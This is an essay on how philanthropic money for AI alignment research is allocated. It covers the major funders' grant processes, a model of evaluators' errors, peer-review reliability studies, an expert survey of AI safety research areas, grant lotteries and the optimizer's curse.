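# Diversifying alignment research funding against funders' own errors of judgment

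## How alignment money is allocated, and three ways of misjudging an agenda

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. AI companies do some of this research, and philanthropic grants fund much of the rest. A fairly small number of grantmakers decide who gets these grants. They read proposals, look for researchers with promising ideas and recommend sums to the donors. The largest funder by a wide margin is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

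Grantmakers know they make mistakes, and a sensible precaution is to divide their money among several lines of research or let other people allocate part of it. The drawback is that some money then goes to something other than the funder's first choice. How much a funder should diversify depends on how large its mistakes are and whether the people it would ask for a second opinion make the same ones.

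### Agendas and their framings

An alignment agenda is a line of research with its own methods and its own account of the problem, called its framing. Researchers at the nonprofit Redwood Research work on AI control, which Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes as designing safety protocols that stay effective even if a model tries to subvert them. Researchers at Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, want higher confidence that the model is aligned in the first place, and seek it through theory and rigorous experiments, partly automated with AI.

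A grantmaker's opinion of the framing can settle much of the evaluation before she has looked at the team. If she expects theory to arrive too late, Resolution looks expensive and unlikely to help. If she expects a much smarter model to get around any protocol, control seems to offer only a short delay. Two grantmakers could disagree on both points and still agree that both teams are excellent.

Funders cannot quickly learn from experience whether an agenda works, because the systems that worry people most do not exist yet. A method that works on today's models may not work on later ones. OpenAI gave this as a reason for funding outside researchers in February 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company as wanting research "that would matter even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". Success is also hard to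 recognise. If a company runs a control protocol for years and no catastrophe follows, the protocol may have prevented one, or the model may never have done anything the protocol needed to stop.

Grantmakers therefore rely on proxies, such as whether other researchers take up the work they fund. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, concedes that grants are often hard to judge and argues for their value mainly by pointing to influential work that philanthropy paid for. Coefficient likewise notes that control research now takes place at the UK's AI Security Institute. Such uptake is decent evidence that other researchers found an agenda convincing. It is weaker evidence that the agenda is right, and weaker still if those researchers share the funders' framing. 80,000 Hours compares grantmakers to venture capitalists, which seems fair as a description of the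 daily work, but venture capitalists get clearer feedback because they eventually learn whether a company was sold or failed.

### From first conversation to payment

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual route to a grant in five stages. Most grants begin when a staff member, the investigator, identifies a person or organisation and arranges a conversation. If the conversation is promising, she writes a short note for her manager or another senior colleague. If that colleague agrees, she begins a full investigation, which typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, or four to six months for complex and multi-year commitments.

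According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety grantmakers do less arithmetic than grantmakers in some other areas of philanthropy and rely mostly on personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar past grants. Much of their information comes from applicants, who have an incentive to present their plans favorably, so investigators also ask former colleagues and neutral experts. When the experts disagree, the investigator decides whose opinion to trust or forms her own synthesis, so several outside opinions can be reduced to a single judgment.

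Next she sends a longer write-up to her manager and senior leadership for approval, which often takes a week or two, according to the process page. But Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the primary investigator.

After that, Coefficient recommends the grant to the body that will pay it, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which does legal checks and makes its own formal decision. This step adds little independent review of merit. Historically, over 99.5% of the grants that reached it were paid, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone. In 2024, the median time from formal approval to payment was 22 days for American nonprofits and for individuals, and 76 days for universities outside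 the United States.

By default, the grantee then doesn't have to submit a formal written report. The investigator checks in, often every six months, and there is a new investigation before any renewal. Coefficient therefore relies largely on the person who made a judgment to learn whether it was sound.

The process has also become much faster. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for an institute he is setting up. It says it moves quickly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years and because staff time is the main limit on how much good it can do, both of which are serious reasons. But some proposals no longer get a second or third look, though Coefficient says it cut steps especially for grants clearly above its bar, where another reader was least likely to change the outcome.

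Other funders are also short of time. Zvi Mowshowitz has served three times as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which takes advice from outside evaluators. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025), he reports that he worked well beyond the required hours in the last two rounds and still could not seriously investigate every application that might have been exciting, so he had to rely heavily on heuristics.

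### How few people decide

In 2024 Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building. In 2025 it committed $351 million, and for 2026 it expects more than $1 billion. August 2026 alone accounted for $352 million, slightly more than the whole of the previous year. (80,000 Hours has a figure of over $400 million for 2025, which Coefficient supplied privately, apparently on a wider definition of AI safety.)

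Coefficient is by far the largest grantmaker in the field. An 80,000 Hours profile cites an estimate that it made up well over half of AI safety funding through 2024. The field is small enough that Coefficient is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours and once employed the profile's author. Most of Coefficient's money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts his personal fortune at $11 billion, with roughly another $10 billion already in their foundation, Good Ventures.

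Individual grants have grown with the total. Most of Coefficient's grants above $20 million for work on global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million to Resolution, is nearly as much as it committed to the entire area in 2024. According to Resolution, $108 million of this is a base amount and the other $52 million depends on its hiring success and computing needs. Coefficient will initially be Resolution's sole funder, and six weeks passed between their first conversation and confirmation of the grant. The one-sign-off rule applies to typical grants, which this was not, so the rule doesn't imply that only two people made the decision. Still, individual grantmakers handle large sums. Two Coefficient grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, expects a newly hired AI grantmaker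 to direct over $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million.

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving wrote that it and Good Ventures held "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and that other funders "can correct our blind spots and make new bets". As an example, it said it had been slow to act on the view that progress in AI capabilities was raising the returns to technical safety work, and was now trying to catch up. A separate fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), had already been paying for some work of that kind.

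The article is an appeal to new donors, so Coefficient had little to lose by admitting that more donors would help. Being slow to act on a view is also different from holding the wrong view, although the effect on researchers who went without grants may have been the same. And the verdict is Coefficient's own, made in hindsight, with no measure of the harm the delay caused. But the doubling of its commitments in 2025 is consistent with its account, and the example shows a funder with experienced staff erring in one direction across a whole class of work while someone outside acted without waiting for it.

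New donors may dilute Coefficient's share. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of OpenAI, plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 and has pledged $25 billion over an unstated period to health and "AI resilience", according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Only part of this money can go to alignment. The foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists the safety of AI models as one of the resilience programme's four initial areas, alongside biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. It also describes technical alignment as central but now only part of the puzzle.

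Anthropic is the other source. It went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of equity. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the listing Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, projected about $40 billion a year in new American philanthropy from AI wealth, but his projection covers every cause and assumes that OpenAI lists too. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) adds that older funders such as Moskovitz are probably exposed to AI valuations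 as well, so a crash could hit most of the field's donors at once. The risk of losing that money is a good reason to want different kinds of donors, but it is separate from the risk that donors choose badly.

### A model of the errors

Splitting an evaluator's score into parts helps identify what kind of mistake a funder has made. An evaluator here is anyone whose judgment informs a funding decision, whether as an investigator, adviser or approver.

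**score = true merit + shared bias + the evaluator's own bias + noise**

True merit is a grant's expected value, given everything anyone could have found out at the time. A grant can therefore fail without having been a mistake, and funders who make risky bets expect most of them to fail. The other three terms are errors.

In an invented example, a team of four asks for $2 million to build monitors that read a model's internal activations and raise an alarm when the model is being deceptive. The funder scores proposals from 0 to 100 and funds any that score above 65. This proposal's true merit, which nobody ever sees, is 60.

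Shared bias is error in the same direction across a group of evaluators. The investigator and everyone she consults learned the subject in the same few programmes, and all of them are too sure that deception leaves a readable trace in a model's activations. This overconfidence raises each of their scores by about 12 points.

She also distrusts teams without a publication record more than the evidence warrants, so she takes off 5 points. This is her own bias, because she would do it on any day and her colleagues would not.

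Finally, she read the proposal straight after a very bad one, and of the two referees she phoned, only the enthusiastic one answered. This adds 3 points of noise, which is error that varies unpredictably from one judgment to the next. Other fields have measured how large such noise is in practice.

Her score is 60 + 12 − 5 + 3 = 70, and the team gets its money.

Suppose the funder wants to check the estimate. If the investigator could score the proposal afresh many times, the noise would average out and leave her at 67. If the funder instead asked many colleagues from the same circle, their individual biases would average out too, because any tilt they had in common would count as shared bias by definition. The average would then be 72. This is further from the truth than 67 only because the investigator's own bias happened to offset part of the shared one. But averaging within the circle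 will always settle on merit plus shared bias, and the colleagues' close agreement will make the funder more confident in the result.

| Error | In the example | The same investigator scores again | Many evaluators from the same circle | Many evaluators without the circle's tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bias | +12 | remains | remains | disappears |
| Own bias | −5 | remains | averages out | averages out |
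| Noise | +3 | averages out | averages out | averages out |

Whether a bias counts as shared depends on the group. Coefficient's slowness on technical safety work was common across the organisation, so another opinion from inside it would probably not have corrected the error. AISTOF did not have this bias, or had less of it, so in the field as a whole it was one evaluator's own bias. It mattered as much as it did because that evaluator controlled more than half the money.

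A bias that raises a donor's estimate of every alignment agenda equally does not distort the choice among them, though it may lead the donor to spend too much on alignment and too little on malaria. The choice suffers when a bias favours some agendas over others, and framings of the alignment problem are an obvious place to look for such a bias. Coefficient Giving's conflict-of-interest policy acknowledges that its investigators are often closely tied to the other funders and grantees in their fields. The policy covers personal and financial relationships, for which disclosure seems a reasonable remedy. It is less clear how a grantmaker would disclose having learned what the alignment problem is from the people now applying for money to solve it.

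The model is crude because it treats merit as a single number, even though the value of another $2 million also depends on how much funding an agenda already has.

### Spreading money and spreading decisions

A funder that distrusts its scores can do two quite different things about it.

One option is to spread money across agendas. The funder keeps its staff and its scores, but also funds some work that it ranks second or fifth. This doesn't make the scores more accurate, but it limits the damage from a wrong one. It helps against all three errors, including shared bias, as long as the agendas don't all depend on the same mistake. In the invented case, if deception leaves no trace in activations, four teams that read activations would all fail, but a team whose control protocols treat the model as a black box would be unaffected.

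The alternative is to spread decisions across people, which aims to reduce the errors themselves or at least keep them from all affecting the same agendas. Pooling several evaluators' scores reduces noise and individual biases. If each evaluator gets a separate budget instead, one person's blind spot affects only that person's share of the money. Adding evaluators helps against a shared bias only to the extent that they come from outside the group that has it.

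A single grantmaker can fund ten agendas, all chosen from the list that occurred to her, and ten grantmakers with separate budgets can all fund the same agenda. Resolution plans a portfolio of interacting research areas and has a small budget for regranting (passing money on to researchers elsewhere), so the $160 million will buy some variety. But one organisation, with one view of what alignment research lacks, will choose that variety, and it follows from a single funder's decision. Coefficient says it wants to bet big from the start where it has high conviction, and there is a real case for that too.

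The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, does more to spread both. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports £27 million for about 60 projects, with an expert advisory board that includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, in subjects as different as economics and cryptography. The whole fund is about a fifth the size of the Resolution grant.

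OpenAI gave it $7.5 million and, according to Business Today, promised not to influence how it selects projects. That promise was probably right, but it means the gift added a donor to the field without adding anyone who decides what to fund. The same can happen on a larger scale. Coefficient Giving said in 2025 that it was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety and would build a portfolio of recommendations for each. Those donors can decline the recommendations, and Coefficient welcomes rival advisers such as AISTOF and Longview Philanthropy. But a donor who accepts the portfolio unchanged adds money without adding their own judgment about what to fund.

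New institutions also recruit from a small pool. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen, a former Coefficient managing director, although for its work on diseases, and announced in September 2026 that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had joined its board. KSL reports that Berger has said he does not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in spending the coming wealth. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, many of them about to become rich. They could add many independent judgments about which alignment research to fund, or very few if most of them ask the same advisers.

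## How much evaluators disagree about the merit of research

When two evaluators give the same proposal different scores, at least one of them has misjudged it. Scholars of peer review have measured these differences for decades, mostly at government science funders, which routinely have several reviewers score each application. Alignment funders tend to rely on one investigator per grant, so they produce little such data. In one survey, however, AI safety experts rated the same research areas, and their ratings differed about as much as reviewers' scores do elsewhere.

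### Score reliability

Score reliability, written r, is the share of the variation in evaluators' scores that reflects real differences in merit. Suppose the true merit of a funder's applications has a variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10 points) and a single reviewer's errors have a variance of 300. Then:

**r = variance of merit / (variance of merit + variance of errors) = 100 / 400 = 0.25**

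If r were 1, scores would differ only because proposals do. If it were 0, the scores would contain no information about merit.

Nobody observes merit, so statisticians estimate r from the scores that several reviewers give each proposal. They estimate the variance of the errors from how much reviewers differ over the same proposal. They use the variance between proposals' average scores, corrected for the noise left in those averages, as a proxy for the variance of merit. Comparing the two variances gives an estimate of r called an intraclass correlation, which is also the correlation to expect between the scores of two randomly chosen reviewers of the same proposal.

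Averaging several independent reviewers raises reliability according to the Spearman–Brown formula, where k is the number of reviewers:

**reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)**

If one reviewer's score has a reliability (r) of 0.25, the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.5, and it takes nine reviewers to reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability. Some papers report the reliability of one reviewer's score and others that of the average, so one paper could report 0.25 and another 0.6 for the same funder.

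This method cannot detect bias that reviewers share. If every reviewer adds 12 points to proposals to read a model's activations, those proposals' average scores rise and the calculation counts the increase as merit. Published estimates of r are therefore too high wherever reviewers share a bias that favours some proposals over others.

### What grant reviewers agree on

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews of applications to four Norwegian funders between 2013 and 2024. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging an application's reviews, typically three to five, raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application, which hardly any funder could afford.

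Results from other countries are similar. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) analysed 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund and found an inter-rater reliability of 0.26. An early study of the US National Science Foundation found values from 0.17 to 0.37. Agreement is slightly higher among journal reviewers. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies and found a mean of 0.34. Journal reviewers can see the finished research, so it would be surprising if they agreed less than people judging a plan.

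Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, by putting all scores on a common scale, would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most disagreement comes from how particular reviewers respond to particular applications. Some of it is presumably a stable taste for certain kinds of work (an own bias, in the terms of the error model) and some is chance, but separating the two would require reviewers to score the same application twice, and funders don't ask them to.

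Expertise doesn't reduce disagreement much either. Reviewers whom the Norwegian funders had picked for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, although they may also have received more difficult applications. Reviewers responsible for an in-depth assessment disagreed about 6% less. This is a little discouraging for alignment funders, who rely on a few specialists and hope that careful investigation will make up for their small number.

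The best-known experiment, reported in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), replicated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research. Forty-three reviewers assessed 25 real applications, and neither their scores nor their written critiques showed any agreement about which applications were better. Part of the problem was how reviewers turned their opinions into scores. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) quotes one of the investigators as saying that each reviewer was self-consistent, but that different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

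The reviewers sat on four mock panels, so the team could also observe the effect of discussion. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.08 before the panels met. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within each panel, but agreement between panels was −0.05, so the panels had converged on different views. When a funder's staff agree about a grant after discussing it, their agreement is therefore poor evidence that another team would have reached the same view.

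Disagreement on this scale changes who gets money. In 2011 Nicholas Graves, Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke repeatedly resampled the panel members' scores for 2,705 applications to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council to estimate how often each application would have won funding. About 9% were always funded, 61% never were, and the other 29% were funded in some draws but not others. The panels consistently rejected most of the weak applications, but most of the funded ones owed their success partly to who happened to be on the panel.

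### Strong proposals are harder to tell apart

All 25 applications in the NIH experiment had won funding, some after a revision. This matters because r depends on both how much the proposals differ and how good the reviewers are.

In the example above, merit had a variance of 100 and errors a variance of 300. If the funder could identify the best fifth of applications without a mistake, merit within that fifth would have a variance of about 22 (assuming a bell curve). Among those applications r would be 22/322, or 0.07, even though the reviewers were as good as before. Statisticians call this range restriction, and it could account for most of the gap between the NIH result and the Norwegian one.

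But the explanation assumes that the original NIH panels chose well. If they had picked the top fifth by average scores with a reliability of 0.5, they would have picked many mediocre applications and rejected some excellent ones. The variance of merit among the selected applications would then be about 61, and r would fall only to 0.17. Defending peer review by saying that Pier's applications were all excellent therefore assumes part of what the experiment was meant to test.

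The small sample is a better reason to doubt the estimate of zero. With 25 applications and two to four reviewers for each, the usual statistical methods can estimate exactly zero when the true value is higher, and the data were compatible with an r of up to about 0.14. But a later experiment, in which 412 scientists scored 48 NIH proposals, also found low agreement, even though half of the proposals had been rejected. It put the reliability of three reviewers' combined scores at 0.2, which implies an r of less than 0.1 for a single reviewer.

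Other studies show the effect of a narrow range more clearly. *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* describes a two-round competition in which about a third of applicants advanced to the second round. The reliability of ratings was 0.54 in the first round and 0.25 in the second, although the criteria also changed. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81–82% of the time for poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the time for the best ones. Pairs with more expertise did not agree more often.

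Other studies report very high agreement, but their results need careful interpretation. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* found that independent reviewers of these European fellowships gave closely matching scores, and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. Reviewers who give nearly every proposal a high score will agree closely even if they can't tell which is best. The Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, had the smallest average disagreement of the four but also the lowest reliability, because its scores were so close together.

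A funder can't simply correct for range restriction, because its difficult decisions fall within the narrow range. Any competent grantmaker can reject an incoherent alignment proposal. Choosing between Redwood's control research and Resolution's theory means comparing two serious teams that several people have already vetted, so the relevant r is the lower r for a shortlist.

### Whether the scores predict anything

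Reviewers could disagree a great deal and still be right on average. Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested this on 137,215 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008, in a 2015 paper that appears with annotations in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*. Among grants from the same field and year whose applicants had similar careers, a score one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) was associated with 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations. Scores were most informative among the best-rated grants, the opposite of what one would expect from range restriction.

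Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall replied a year later. They re-analysed the 102,740 grants in the same data with scores in the top 20 percentiles, which is roughly where funding decisions now fall. They concluded, in the words of their title, that "NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity".

Both papers can be right. The average grant in the data led to 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 44 citations, and the standard deviation between grants was 574. A gap of 44 is clear across more than a hundred thousand grants, but it is small compared with the variation between individual grants. A funder that makes thousands of awards therefore gains from following the scores, while one choosing between two research institutes learns much less from them.

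Even if reviewers' ratings only weakly predict how projects turn out, the reviewers may not have misjudged merit, because a project worth funding can still fail. Citations are also a flawed measure of outcomes because they reflect what other researchers found useful, and those researchers may share the reviewers' tastes.

One result in Li and Agha's data supports giving grantmakers discretion. About 1% of the grants had scores too poor to win funding normally, but NIH programme officers funded them anyway. Among those grants, worse scores went with more citations. The officers seem to have known something that the panels didn't, but they made such exceptions so rarely that this is weak evidence of how well they would do if they chose every grant.

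In 2014, the organisers of the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. If the committees had accepted the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed on a bit more than a third. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers and found a similar rate of disagreement. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

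Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the NeurIPS programme in 2014, re-examined that year's submissions seven years later. They estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective. They found no correlation between score and later citations among accepted papers, but did find one among rejected papers that had been published elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. This agrees with Graves and Fang but not with Li and Agha, who found scores most informative at the top of the range. NeurIPS seems the closer match for alignment, since many alignment researchers publish there and machine learning and alignment both change quickly.

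### How experts rate research on AI safety

The nearest thing to a reliability study of alignment agendas is a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers, many of them first authors of papers the survey cites as examples of an area, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Each respondent picked the categories they knew and rated the areas within them.

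The experts rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed with two statements about each area. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gives a "promise" score of up to 25.

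| Research area | Promise (rank) | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 21.25 (1st) | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3–4 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 20.22 (2nd) | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
| Tests for scheming, deception, persuasion and situational awareness | 20.19 (3rd) | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 19.70 (4th) | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
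| Controlling untrusted models | 17.00 (15th) | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Debate | 14.35 (32nd) | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 10.86 (60th) | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6–7 |

The top area's perfect score for importance comes from three raters. If individual ratings of an area typically have a standard deviation of about 1 point, an average of three has a standard error of almost 0.6, so the 0.75-point gap in importance between the first and ninth areas could easily be due to chance. The last three areas also had three raters each. Areas with few raters tend to land at the top and bottom of a ranking because their averages vary most. The ranking leaves out 29 of the 105 areas because too few people rated them.

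The appendix on consensus is more useful than the ranking. Experts agreed most about detecting latent capabilities, where 16 people's ratings had a variance of 0.38 for importance and 0.20 for tractability. The other four areas of strong agreement were multi-agent security, validating interpretability methods, evaluation methodology and monitoring AI agents. All have high average ratings, which somewhat exaggerates the consensus because ratings near 5 have little room to vary.

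Research on building verifiable and robust AI architectures was at the other extreme, with a variance among its 12 raters of 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability. Picking numbers from 1 to 5 at random would give an expected variance of 2. The raters disagreed more than that, which can happen only if many of them gave scores near opposite ends of the scale. Feature and circuit analysis, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts, had a variance of 2.95 for importance.

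The experts thus agreed that someone should test whether interpretability methods work, but disagreed about whether one of the main methods matters. O'Brien and colleagues observe more generally that experts tend to agree about evaluating and monitoring models, and to disagree about the mechanisms meant to make them safe. People can value better evaluations under almost any framing of the alignment problem. But alignment funders have to make choices such as whether verifiable architectures are worth building, and those depend much more on the framing they start from.

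The published tables also allow a rough estimate of r. The average importance ratings of the 76 ranked areas have a variance of about 0.44, but some of that is noise because only a few people rated each area. If individual ratings of the same area have a variance of 1, noise accounts for about 0.19 of the 0.44, given how many people rated each area. Real differences between areas account for the other 0.25, so r is 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2.

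The assumed variance of 1 is a guess, since the survey gives variances for only 15 areas, chosen because they were extreme. A variance of 0.6 would make r about 0.35, and a variance of 1.5 would make it about 0.1. The calculation also treats raters as interchangeable, although they chose which areas to rate. People who have made a career in an area may well think it important, and if they are its only raters, their enthusiasm raises its average rating and looks like merit. Still, the estimate of 0.2 is very close to what grant reviewers achieve.

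The ranking is now old. Reasoning models were new in early 2025, and O'Brien and colleagues already noted that research problems had emerged since the survey closed. Disagreements that come from different framings have probably outlasted the ranking.

### Drawing lots

If reviewers can't tell good proposals apart, a funder could use a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak applications and the funder chooses at random among the rest. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications* reports that Pier and her co-authors recommended this approach after their NIH experiment.

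Several funders have tried awarding grants by lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots among eligible applications for its small Explorer grants since 2013. In a survey of applicants, 63% found a lottery acceptable for Explorer grants, but only 40% did for other kinds of grant. The British Academy began a trial with its small research grants in 2022 and reported more applications, from a wider range of researchers. These results don't establish that lotteries fund better research, which would take years of following both funded and unfunded applicants.

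There is good reason to expect a lottery to fund slightly worse research, because scores that predict merit only weakly are still better than chance. With r at 0.2 and normally distributed merit and errors, the higher-scoring of two proposals is the better one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If Li and Agha are right that scores are most informative among the best applications, a lottery among those applications loses the most information.

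The case for a lottery therefore has to rest on its other benefits. It saves reviewers from trying to draw distinctions they can't, and applicants from polishing proposals to gain a slight edge. It also prevents a bias that reviewers share from affecting which finalists get funded, although that bias can still affect who becomes a finalist. Reviewers seem to penalise unusual methods, for instance. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, where lower scores are better, a control text received an average score of 1.95 and a version with a risky approach received 3.49. Scores for the risky version also varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.35 against 0.93. If reviewers are wrong to mark such proposals down, a lottery among all competent applications would give those proposals a better chance.

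A lottery would probably not suit the largest alignment grants. Coefficient negotiated its $160 million for Resolution with one organisation, and there was no pool of equivalent institutes to draw from. Small grants to individuals are a better fit, especially in rounds where evaluators run out of time. A funder might also choose at random some of the applications it investigates in full. Zvi Mowshowitz had to rely on heuristics to decide which applications to examine closely, and a few random picks would have given the ones his heuristics missed some chance of being read properly.

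### A range for r

The estimates for a single evaluator are closer together than the arguments about them suggest:

| What people scored | r for one evaluator | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Applications to four Norwegian funders | 0.18–0.29 | Hesselberg and colleagues |
| Applications to the Austrian Science Fund | 0.26 | Mutz and colleagues |
| Journal manuscripts | 0.34 (mean of many studies) | Bornmann and colleagues |
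| NIH applications that had won funding | about 0.08 | Carnes and Pier |
| Importance of AI safety research areas | about 0.2 (0.1–0.35) | calculated from O'Brien and colleagues |

For one evaluator's opinion of an alignment proposal, an r between 0.1 and 0.35 is defensible, and 0.2 is a reasonable working figure. The upper end suits a pool of applications of mixed quality, and the lower end suits a shortlist of strong ones. Averaging four independent opinions raises r from 0.2 to 0.5, but the formula behind that increase doesn't apply if the evaluators discussed the proposal before forming their opinions.

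The figures for peer reviewers may understate how much grantmakers agree, since a reviewer may spend a few hours on an application, whereas a full investigation at Coefficient takes months. The extra time must help somewhat, particularly in judging whether a team is competent. But the Norwegian data give little reason to think that depth alone produces agreement, and much of the extra time goes into facts about the team and its plans, which won't settle a disagreement about whether the agenda makes sense.

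For whole agendas, r could well be lower than for single proposals. Reviewers can check a proposal's methods against the standards of a discipline, while an agenda's worth depends on what future AI systems will be like and which framing turns out to be right. Funders also see an already filtered set of agendas, because those without able defenders don't reach them. However, agendas have a longer public record than proposals, with papers and critics that any evaluator can consult, which could raise r. The survey's 0.2 concerns areas about as broad as agendas, so it is some evidence that r for agendas is above zero. But its raters included enthusiasts for each area, so their apparent agreement on merit may partly reflect a shared bias.

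## What noise alone justifies

If evaluators' scores have a reliability of about 0.2, most of the variation in them is error. In 2009 a commenter on the blog of GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities, pointed out that investors diversify because of "the risk that your assessment isn't correct", and asked whether the same reasoning applies to giving. It applies only with an additional premise, and how much a funder should spread its money depends heavily on that premise.

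### The argument and its missing premise

The argument has four steps:

1. The funder's estimates of merit are noisy.
2. The agenda with the highest estimate may therefore not be the best one.
3. A funder that gives everything to that agenda may be giving everything to the wrong one.
4. The funder should therefore divide its money.

Noise alone doesn't justify splitting the money, because whatever the top agenda doesn't get has to go to one that looks worse. Suppose that, after allowing for noise, a funder expects one agenda to achieve 6.8 units of good per million dollars and another to achieve 5.2. If returns are constant, giving $10 million to the first achieves 68 units on average, and splitting it evenly achieves 60. Splitting also makes both very bad and very good outcomes less likely.

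The economist Steven Landsburg made this argument about charity in Slate in 1997. A donor who gives her first $100 to the aid agency CARE has judged it worthier than, say, a cancer charity. Unless her $100 has noticeably reduced the need for CARE's work, the same judgment should send her next $100 there too. Landsburg anticipated the objection that she might be wrong, but that possibility doesn't change her best guess between the first donation and the second.

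*The one charity theorem* gives a short proof that a donor making a small enough gift does best by giving everything to the charity where an extra dollar adds most, because any smooth measure of the good done is close to a straight line over such a gift. Uncertainty about how much a dollar adds doesn't change the conclusion, since the donor can average over the possibilities for each charity and then compare the averages.

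Some donors want to split their gifts anyway, and *pragmatic bayesian diversification of giving* defends the practice. It recommends working out the best gift under each of several models of the world and averaging those gifts. In its example, one option is worth 15 and the other 15 + x. When x is below 10, the method splits the money evenly and achieves 15 + x/2, which is less than giving everything to the better option would achieve. The paper concedes that this may be "risk aversion introduced through the backdoor". A donor is entitled to be risk-averse, but risk aversion about her own impact is an odd motive in alignment, because she would be accepting a slightly higher chance of catastrophe to feel surer that her own money had helped.

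The missing premise is diminishing returns. *Philanthropic diversification* notes that when a donation is very large or the charity is very small, each further dollar can achieve so much less that another charity becomes the better choice. Large alignment grants are often in this position. Part of Resolution's grant depends on its hiring and computing needs, presumably because it couldn't use the money well otherwise. More money also can't raise an agenda's chance of working above the chance that its framing is right.

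Diminishing returns would justify dividing the money even if the funder's estimates were perfect. Noise in those estimates can justify dividing it more evenly than diminishing returns alone would.

### Why the top-ranked agenda is probably overrated

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if none of their estimates is biased. Suppose three options have the same merit and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will on average be 0.85 too high. This average overestimate rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten, because having more estimates makes it more likely that at least one is far too high.

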